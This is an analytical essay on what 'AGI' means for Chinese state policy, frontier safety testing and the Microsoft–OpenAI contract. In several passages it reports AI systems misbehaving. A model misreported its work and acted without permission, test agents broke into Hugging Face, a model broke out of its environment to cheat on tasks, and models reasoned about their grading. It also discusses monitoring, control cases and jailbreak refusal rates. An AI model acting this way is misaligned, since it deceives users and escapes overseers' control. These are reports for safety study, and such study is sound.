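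Analysts disagree about whether the State Council's "AI+" plan, issued in August 2025, aims at AGI. The plan is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Jamestown Foundation argues that it made AGI a national goal, because it calls for scientific foundation models, AI agents and an "intelligent economy". Chan replies that the plan makes no direct reference to AGI. None of the passages that the Jamestown Foundation quotes includes *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a government could want everything in them without wanting AGI.

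The same difficulty affects the Jamestown Foundation's reading of a meeting at China's industry ministry that June. The ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models" and "industry-specific large models", and the foundation took this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But *tongyong* ("general") almost certainly means "general-purpose" here, since general large models already existed and the ministry was contrasting them with models for particular industries.

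The phrase returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026. Planners promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", just after a list of other technologies to encourage, such as AI agents and robots. A user of the forum LessWrong posted the sentence under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but complained that the subject got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan contains the same phrase, so this is true only if the phrase meant something else then.

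"AGI" is the more natural translation in 2026, because China already had many general-purpose models and its planners hardly needed to explore paths to them. But "explore" is a weak commitment compared with the "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" that the same plan calls for in computer chips and several other technologies. Trivium China suggests that the government isn't convinced that larger models are the only route to AGI, or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

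### The case that the state is pursuing AGI

The best evidence that China's government is aiming at AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), created in 2020 with the backing of the Beijing city government and the national science ministry. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead it. BIGAI aims to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so it passes the design test under most definitions, however its name is translated. In October 2022, it also began hosting China's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. Part of the Chinese state is therefore supporting people who are trying to build AGI.

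CSET's 2023 study looked for such work in scientific papers, collecting 850 from 2018 to 2022, by more than 2,000 authors, on subjects such as memory, common sense, planning and learning from a few examples. Sixty-one of the papers discussed AGI itself rather than working on a particular part of it. The researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. The study is good evidence about the scientists, but weaker evidence about the government's priorities. The researchers excluded thousands of papers on routine uses of AI, and they say their collection isn't meant to represent Chinese AI research as a whole. Many of the 850 papers resemble the work of the imaginary university group that improves memory, which contributes to AGI without necessarily aiming at it.

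*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) goes further and calls AGI a goal of the national government. It describes a plan to use Wuhan, a large inland city, as a test bed. An institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as its chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator" there, a virtual society with millions of inhabitants. Officials could use it to predict the effects of a policy or monitor how crowds move. Its researchers also expect AI agents to learn by acting in this simulated world, much as a child does in the real one, and eventually to become AGI. China's main science funder included related simulation work in its January 2025 guide for research on general AI.

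The simulator shows how hard it is to separate the two aims, because a city government might want it for policing and planning even if it never led to AGI. Wuhan's computing centres also have mixed purposes. Hannas and colleagues report that their total capacity was due to reach 30 exaflops (30 billion billion operations a second) in 2025, about what 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do. But the centres also do genome sequencing, aerospace work and jobs for local businesses. The main AI centre alone was serving about 300 companies in September 2024.

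The Jamestown Foundation offers the best argument for connecting these projects to national policy. It says that frontier research and widespread use are two parts of one strategy, since useful products bring in money and political support, while research gives the state control of the underlying technology. If so, officials' interest in AI for factories and hospitals doesn't show that they are uninterested in AGI. That reasoning is fair, but the Jamestown Foundation still needs separate evidence that the strategy includes AGI. Much of the evidence it offers is local, including a Shanghai programme with several branches of general AI and competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia where companies presented applications.

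### The case that the state wants useful AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that China's leaders haven't made AGI a national priority or target. They see no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI, and they report that most of the government's influential advisers think current methods are probably inadequate for reaching it. They say the government mainly wants AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

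Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a government rushing to build AGI would do. It would import every advanced chip it could get, but China limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chipmakers. It would probably gather the country's computing power into a few huge data centres. China is instead working on a long-term network to make better use of scattered centres, and hasn't taken over those of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. It would also keep its best models secret, but China promotes models that anyone can download.

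These observations are strong evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI, but weaker evidence that it isn't aiming at it. A patient government that expected America to cut off its chip supply might restrict imports because it wanted AGI in 2040 without depending on Nvidia. Chan himself says that many people in China expect to catch up quickly if America gets there first, so they could want AGI without hurrying.

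Spending supports the same conclusion as Chan's other evidence. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025), a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's race to AGI, mentions projects on *tongyong rengong zhineng* that the industry ministry funded after the Politburo's statement. The projects were to have data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, about 1% of the 100,000 in the largest American clusters of the time. The same funding round also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse. The believer's best figure is the 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that the state-owned Bank of China promised to AI over five years. The sceptic answers that this money was also for robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft.

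ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, but its evidence stops in early 2025. Chan returned to the question in April 2026, after the Five-Year Plan came out. He told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. He also said that China does have a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, to make its own chips. That programme shows where the government puts its effort when it is determined, though better chips would also help it build AGI.

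Chan's statement to Congress is slightly too strong, because his own essay lists state-run AGI institutes and the Five-Year Plan mentions AGI. Hannas and colleagues err in the other direction by treating the work of such institutes as evidence of a national race. A large government supports many kinds of research, so BIGAI's aim is not necessarily China's, just as a researcher's ambition at Salesforce was not necessarily the company's. The available evidence suggests China's central government considers AGI a research subject worth supporting, but its main goal is the widespread use of AI.

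Chan thinks China is unlikely to be hiding a larger programme, partly because official documents and state-run institutes use the phrase openly. If the government were trying to conceal an interest in AGI, it would presumably also stop business leaders from talking about it.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Several Chinese companies clearly want AGI, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose founder said he chose the name because reaching AGI was his "moonshot". The Jamestown Foundation quotes the head of Alibaba calling AGI a certainty, and infers that the Party-state now considers it attainable and necessary. But Alibaba is a private company, and its chief executive doesn't speak for the government. Zilan Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

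The government and the companies aren't completely separate, because the state can help companies or hold them back. State-led funds invested in the model developer Zhipu in March 2025. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the government's annual work report, which then mentioned the wide application of large models but not AGI. In 2023, the government made Baidu wait months for a licence to offer its ERNIE chatbot to the general public. These actions fit a government that values AI companies for their products and wants to control what the public can use, but they don't show that it has adopted the companies' goal.

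### What American policy has to do with the translation

The answer matters in Washington because many American arguments for building AGI quickly rely on competition with China. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. OpenAI has also cited competition with China in arguing against copyright rules that might slow American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such arguments through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

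If China's government is mainly pursuing widespread use of AI, the most urgent form of this argument fails. America would have more time to test its systems or negotiate, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is much more room for cooperation than American policymakers assume. A weaker form would still hold, because a Chinese company might reach AGI without any national plan and the government could then take control of it. That possibility is a reason to watch companies such as DeepSeek and keep a lead over them, but it doesn't require a crash programme.

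The opposite mistake could also be harmful. If America slowed down because it thought China wasn't interested in AGI, and Hannas and Chang turned out to be right that China had been working on it all along, America might lose its lead. CSET's 2023 study says that one-sided restrictions are risky, but it also cites the Cold War "missile gap" as an example of how secrecy can lead rivals to false assumptions and an escalating series of countermeasures. An American race to AGI might similarly lead China to start one.

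### Evidence that would separate the readings

The following kinds of evidence would be more useful than further quotations from Chinese leaders, which won't settle the question if they contain the same ambiguous phrase.

| Evidence | A state drive for AGI | A policy of general-purpose AI | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | Dates by which systems must reach a level of ability, such as doing most office work unaided | Dates by which businesses and public services must be using AI | Chan finds timelines for adoption but not for an explosive rise in ability |
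| Computing power | The state gathers chips into a few centres to train the largest possible models | The state spreads access among many users | Scattered centres, with a long-term plan to connect them |
| Imported chips | As many as possible | Limits that protect Chinese chipmakers | Limits on Nvidia's H200 |
| Release of models | The best models stay secret | Anyone can download them | Mostly downloadable, but possibly changing |

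The release of models is the entry most likely to change. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that leaders of Chinese laboratories felt no pressure from the government to close their models. Other reports at the time indicated that the government was considering restricting exports of the most advanced models. Such restrictions would be only weak evidence against Chan's reading, since a government might also want to keep a valuable commercial product or a hacking tool from foreigners.

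Specific targets would be clearer evidence of the government's aim. Chinese ministries normally follow a Five-Year Plan with more detailed documents, which will have to turn "explore development paths" into budgets and projects. If the ministries pay for factory robots and call it *tongyong rengong zhineng*, "general-purpose AI" will have been the right translation. But setting a date for a system that can learn any job a person can, and giving one organisation enough chips to attempt it, would show that the government is aiming at AGI, however the term is translated.

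## Does safety evaluation depend on whether a developer is aiming at AGI?

Analysts have to infer what a government or company wants, but safety testers can examine the model itself. They don't need to know whether a developer wants AGI to test whether its model can break into a bank's computers. The developer's aim becomes more relevant when testers have to prepare for systems that nobody has built yet.

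### How developers test a model

Many large developers have a frontier safety policy, a set of company rules that link what a model can do to the precautions it needs. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published such a policy. They include Cohere, which has not announced any plan to build AGI.

Under these policies, testers measure a model's dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also check its behaviour, such as whether it admits failing at a task. They then compare its abilities with a capability threshold, a level at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. If the model has reached it, the developer adds those safeguards or withholds the model.

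OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's launch, shows how this worked for hacking. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, the testers built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model and also exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first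 model to reach the threshold.

OpenAI then had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something without permission. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software that monitors its reasoning and can stop it, and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. In a test with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10), which is one reason to have monitoring as well as refusals.

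To check for the second danger, the testers gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. The previous model tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

OpenAI decides for itself whether its models' safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model.

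### Where AGI appears in the frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions AGI in its first sentence, which gives the company's mission, and then turns to specific dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with new laws, repeats the mission and sorts risks into hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *Preparedness Framework* may soon be out of date, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun a new version in August.

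Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February, saying it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The current version is organised around published risk reports, outside review and a plan for future safety work, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers said in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The pause commitment that the Future of Life Institute recorded for Anthropic in late 2025 is therefore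 a poor guide to its current policy.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns severe risks from "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that this version combines the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of AI that automates AI research, and criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind staff connected the framework with AGI in a blog post on the previous version, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), which described managing risks "as capabilities advance toward artificial general intelligence".

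| Framework | What it is built around | Where AGI appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself | In the mission statement at the start |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review | In none of the headings |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks | In the company's blog post about the previous version |

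If OpenAI deleted AGI from its mission statement, Astra would still have reached the same hacking threshold. But some of the thresholds cover abilities that people associate with AGI. A system that could replace OpenAI's researchers would raise concerns about self-improvement whether or not anyone called it AGI.

### The case for ignoring the aim

Suppose Deskhand, the imaginary company that only wants to sell office assistants, and its rival Harrow, which wants to build AGI, trained identical models. If Harrow's model could help a terrorist make a dangerous virus, so could Deskhand's. An inspector who tested only Harrow's model would miss the same danger in Deskhand's.

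Whether OpenAI was aiming at AGI seems to have made no difference when it evaluated GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it. The model was due in October 2026. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

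Each fault makes the other more dangerous. An assistant with both might delete a client's files to make space and then report that it had archived them. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

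None of these reasons depends on wanting AGI. Deskhand would have had the same reasons to withhold the model, because its customers don't want an assistant that lies about their files. If anything, OpenAI's aim was a reason to release the model, since its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" and GPT-6.1 Astra needed less help than its predecessor. The case also shows why testers need to check behaviour as well as ability, since the reported problem was how the model acted, and OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a new capability threshold.

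OpenAI chose the tests for Astra 6.1 and judged the results, so another company might have released the same model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. This is a good argument for outside oversight, and it applies equally to companies that aren't aiming at AGI.

### The case for looking at the aim

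Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were still part of OpenAI's research programme, so a test before public release couldn't have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and strengthened the barriers around its test environments. It held back certain larger training runs for longer.

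OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Its *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day the GPT-6.1 news came out, goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

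A good safety case requires knowing what the developer plans to do. Suppose Harrow intends to let its next model write the training code for the one after that. Testers should then ask who will read the code, whether the model could hide a flaw in its successor, and whether anyone could undo the change. Those questions are much less urgent if Deskhand's model will only draft emails, even if the two models are identical. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher gives testers a reason to prepare such questions now.

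Safety testers need to know what a company plans to do, whatever it calls its goal. If Deskhand also let its assistant write training code because that was cheaper than hiring engineers, it would need the same checks as Harrow. The design test is therefore useful to testers because it focuses on what a company is trying to build. The declaration test is much less useful, since a company can describe its goal modestly and still give a model broad access to its research.

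The most detailed plan that uses a definition of AGI is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind's safety team published in April 2025. The team planned for AGI at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. As the Future of Life Institute summarises the paper, it covers four sources of severe harm:

- Misuse, when a person uses the system to do harm.
- Misalignment, when the system pursues something its developers didn't intend.
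- Mistakes, when the system causes harm by accident.
- Structural risks, when harm comes from the way many people and systems interact, even if no single one is at fault.

The paper focuses on technical ways to address misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, the team wants to identify dangerous abilities early and then restrict access, monitor use and protect the model from theft. To address misalignment, the team proposes training the model to behave well and building security around it that limits the damage if the training fails.

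The paper also describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that the safeguards would catch the model if it tried. Inability cases become harder to make as models improve, and a developer could hardly claim that a system as good as the top 1% of programmers is unable to write harmful code. If the team plans for a high level of ability, it can see that it will need control cases and start developing them before it has such a system. This planning depends on the level of ability, and would work just as well if the paper never used the term "AGI".

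OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to view AGI as a single transformative moment but now sees it as continuous progress. On the older view, a developer prepares for one dangerous threshold and might practice by treating even weak models with great caution. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story. On the newer view, developers learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and there is no set date when "AGI evaluation" should begin.

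This approach works best if each model is only a little more capable than the last, but progress isn't always that smooth. On ARC's unfamiliar games, OpenAI's models' scores rose from below 1% to above 60% in four months. Even developers who expect continuous progress need plans for abilities that develop quickly.

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would bring back a kind of general threshold by limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The writer Stephen Downes reports in a commentary that the proposal refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss and shows how uncertain the model is about the next word. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. The measure has the advantage of covering every subject people write about, but nobody knows which value would mark a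 dangerous model. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known outside assessment of how companies are preparing for AGI. It seems to select companies by their importance rather than their aims. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute described the previous edition as covering "the eight major AI companies globally", and the July 2026 edition includes Mistral, whose chief executive says he doesn't believe in AGI.

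A panel of independent experts grades the companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The latest edition has 37 indicators in six domains, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Grades run from F, worth 0 points, to A+, worth 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F overall.

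The domain most relevant to AGI is existential safety. For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute looked for an explicit strategy for controlling or aligning AGI, and for a plan with numerical limits on the risk of failure. It found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though it listed research by all three that would help with one. It found no numerical plan at any company. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, told the institute it didn't yet have a strategy but was working on one.

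Grades for existential safety were still poor in July 2026. The three leading companies received D+, D+ and D, and the other six received F. By contrast, the highest grade for sharing information was B+. If the six domains count equally, a company that went from F to A on existential safety would raise its overall score by only 0.67 points. The existential safety grades are therefore a much better guide to which companies are ready for AGI than the overall ranking.

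A developer's declared aim is also a poor guide to how well it has prepared. DeepSeek calls AGI its ultimate goal, but in winter 2025 the institute found no published DeepSeek policy on existential risk. Anthropic, which avoids the term, ranked first overall in the institute's assessment.

### Grading a company that disclaims AGI

Mistral doesn't believe in AGI, but it trains broad models, and its disbelief doesn't limit what they might become able to do. It is therefore fair to mark the company down for having no plan to control AGI, just as a landlord who is sure his building will never catch fire still has to provide a fire escape. Mistral could reasonably object if it made only narrow systems, such as chess engines.

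A fair test would ask every company that trains models near the frontier what it would do if its next model could carry out a month of AI research by itself or deceive its testers. A company that doesn't want AGI could still earn a high grade, for example by adopting a binding rule to stop training before its models reached that level and letting outsiders check that it complied. Answering "We don't believe in AGI" should earn no credit, because the company might be wrong and because a lower standard for companies that say this would encourage others to say it too.

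The standard should depend on the model, though. A company such as Cohere may not need a long plan about superhuman systems if its models are far from the frontier. It would still need to test those models for the dangers they pose. If Cohere began training the largest models in the world, it would need that plan too.

### Why broad models are hard to test

The developer of a chess engine knows what people will do with it, but users of a general-purpose model invent new uses after its release. Testers therefore can't make a complete list of what to check, though they try to cover a lot. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of health advice, conversations about mental health, invented facts, deception in coding and what the model tells users when its search tool is broken, all before the assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71. It also lists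 tests for unplanned communication between agents.

Even a large number of tests can miss rare failures. Suppose people use a model for 1,000 kinds of task, with any of 50 tools and in any of 20 languages, for a total of a million combinations. If testers pick 1,000 of them at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Up to about 3,000 of the million combinations could still be unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the testers started with a complete list of uses, which they never have for a broad model.

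Software outside the model makes the problem worse. Someone who tested Claude Opus 5 without Nvidia's software for ARC's games would have badly underestimated what the two could do together. Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's testers look for this by checking for "metagaming", their term for when a model reasons about how it will be graded instead of just doing the task.

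All of these difficulties come from breadth, so they affect Deskhand as much as Harrow. A model sold for every kind of office work is harder to test than a chess engine, even if neither developer is aiming at AGI.

### Measuring a model's generality

One response is to measure a few abilities that many uses share instead of trying to test every use. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, which they developed for the European Commission's research service to help officials decide which models are general-purpose, because European law gives the developers of those models extra duties.

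Burden and colleagues began with 14 cognitive abilities, drawing partly on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues also used. To keep testing affordable, they reduced these to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

In their method, testers first rate how much of each ability a test question demands. Adding 2 and 3 demands little quantitative reasoning, for example, while checking a company's accounts demands much more. The testers then use the model's successes and failures at different levels of difficulty to estimate how strong it is in each domain, and compare it with people. Finally, they combine the four results into one measure of generality. A model counts as general-purpose if this measure is above a threshold, which Burden and colleagues leave open because it should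 depend on the context and change over time.

Here is how the last step could work for three imaginary models, with a threshold of 0.5. A score of 1 represents the human comparison group.

| | Office assistant | Speech transcriber | Writing model that is bad at maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Comprehension and expression | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
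| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| **General-purpose?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Depends on the mean** |

The office assistant's arithmetic mean is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.75, so it is general-purpose. It also qualifies under the other two means, which penalise low scores more heavily. The transcriber fails on all three, however many languages it can transcribe. The writing model passes only if testers use the arithmetic mean, which Fourati criticised for hiding weak domains.

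Burden and colleagues also point out that the result can depend on the software around a model. If giving the writing model a calculator raised its quantitative score from 0.1 to 0.5, its geometric mean would rise from 0.49 to 0.73, and the model would count as general-purpose without further training. Burden and colleagues leave officials to decide whether to count such tools.

The method would classify Deskhand's and Harrow's identical models in the same way, as a safety regulator should want. But a model's generality helps determine how widely to test it and is only weak evidence of how dangerous it is. A model that could only design viruses would probably fail the generality test but still need extremely strong safeguards. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest and less likely to ask permission than the model before it, though it might well have scored higher on generality.

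## What happened when contracts and lawsuits depended on the word AGI?

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the word "AGI". Elon Musk also asked a court to rule that one of OpenAI's models was already AGI. The parties to these disputes disagreed about whether OpenAI had built AGI and who was entitled to decide, but none of them doubted that it was trying to.

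### The 2019 clause

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no right to sell it.

The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition, but with "system" instead of "systems", so the contract's definition would probably have excluded a collection of narrow services like the one Eric Drexler imagined.

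OpenAI's nonprofit board decided whether a system qualified as AGI. The definition includes no standard of evidence for that decision, such as a list of jobs or a minimum score. Microsoft could go on selling each new model unless the board decided it was AGI, which would have let the nonprofit withhold it from Microsoft.

Microsoft accepted these terms because its executives didn't expect the clause to matter. The Information reports that they had few reservations because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. According to court documents that GeekWire examined, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Microsoft had the bargaining power to protect what it cared about, since it obtained an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure.

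### A test in dollars

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

People often shortened this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which is misleading. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure was for a single year, but the report describes a total. The Decoder presents the profits as a requirement added to the usual definition. On that reading, the iPhone, which Hendrycks and colleagues used as a counterexample, would have failed the test however much money it made.

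OpenAI still made the decision, but it now needed evidence about profits as well as ability. That favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The profit target may also have been rising. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 put Microsoft's expected return at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. After four increases it would be about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴), before inflation. If the AGI test used that figure, a system that qualified in 2024 might not have qualified in 2028.

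Profit is a poor measure of ability because it also depends on competitors. If five companies each built a system that could do most paid work, competition might push prices so low that none of them could earn $100 billion. By this test, none of them would have AGI, though a monopolist with the same system could pass.

It is also unclear how much access Microsoft could still have lost. The Decoder cites a source who said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But The Information describes a decision by OpenAI's board as the one risk to Microsoft's access.

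### The expert panel

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025, the companies agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone and that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration it made (OpenAI, 2025). As announced, the panel could reject OpenAI's claim but couldn't declare AGI on its own initiative. OpenAI didn't say who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would use.

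A verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Thurrott puts that share at 20%. With annual sales of $50 billion, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft $10 billion for each year without verification. However, the agreement also made a declaration much less risky for Microsoft, which would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI.

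The choice of experts could have decided the outcome, because researchers disagreed about whether existing models had already reached human level. A definition in the contract would have narrowed this disagreement, but the panel would still have had to choose which work to count and how to test it.

### Fixed dates

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger with dates. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, it will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Both Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

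Each company got part of what it would have wanted from a ruling on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights ended without OpenAI having to show that it had built AGI, and Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop. Greg Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" that September therefore did not change the terms between the two companies, although a formal declaration a year earlier could have ended Microsoft's rights.

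| Version | Who decided | What counted | Who gained from a yes | Who gained from a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Outperforming people at most valuable work | OpenAI, which could withhold AGI from Microsoft | Microsoft, which could sell each new model |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | The same, plus the ability to earn investors about $100 billion | OpenAI, but only once its systems could pay investors in full | Microsoft |
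| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not disclosed | OpenAI, which could stop sharing revenue | Microsoft, which kept its exclusive rights and its share |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Dates and a payment cap | Nobody | Nobody |

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and later started a competitor, xAI. In February 2024, he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Brockman in a California state court. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) argued that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He asked the court to rule that both GPT-4 and Q*, a secretive OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, were AGI.

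Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. But a system that can't taste or serve wine can do little of a sommelier's job. Musk also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" weakens his argument, because the contract didn't exclude early versions of AGI from the licence.

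Musk's complaint described AGI as "a general purpose artificial intelligence system" that, like a human, has intelligence for a wide variety of tasks. That description treats AGI and general-purpose AI as nearly the same thing, and GPT-4 arguably fits it. But GPT-4 doesn't come close to meeting the definition in the 2019 contract, which was still secret when Musk sued. Even the best agents of late 2025 failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

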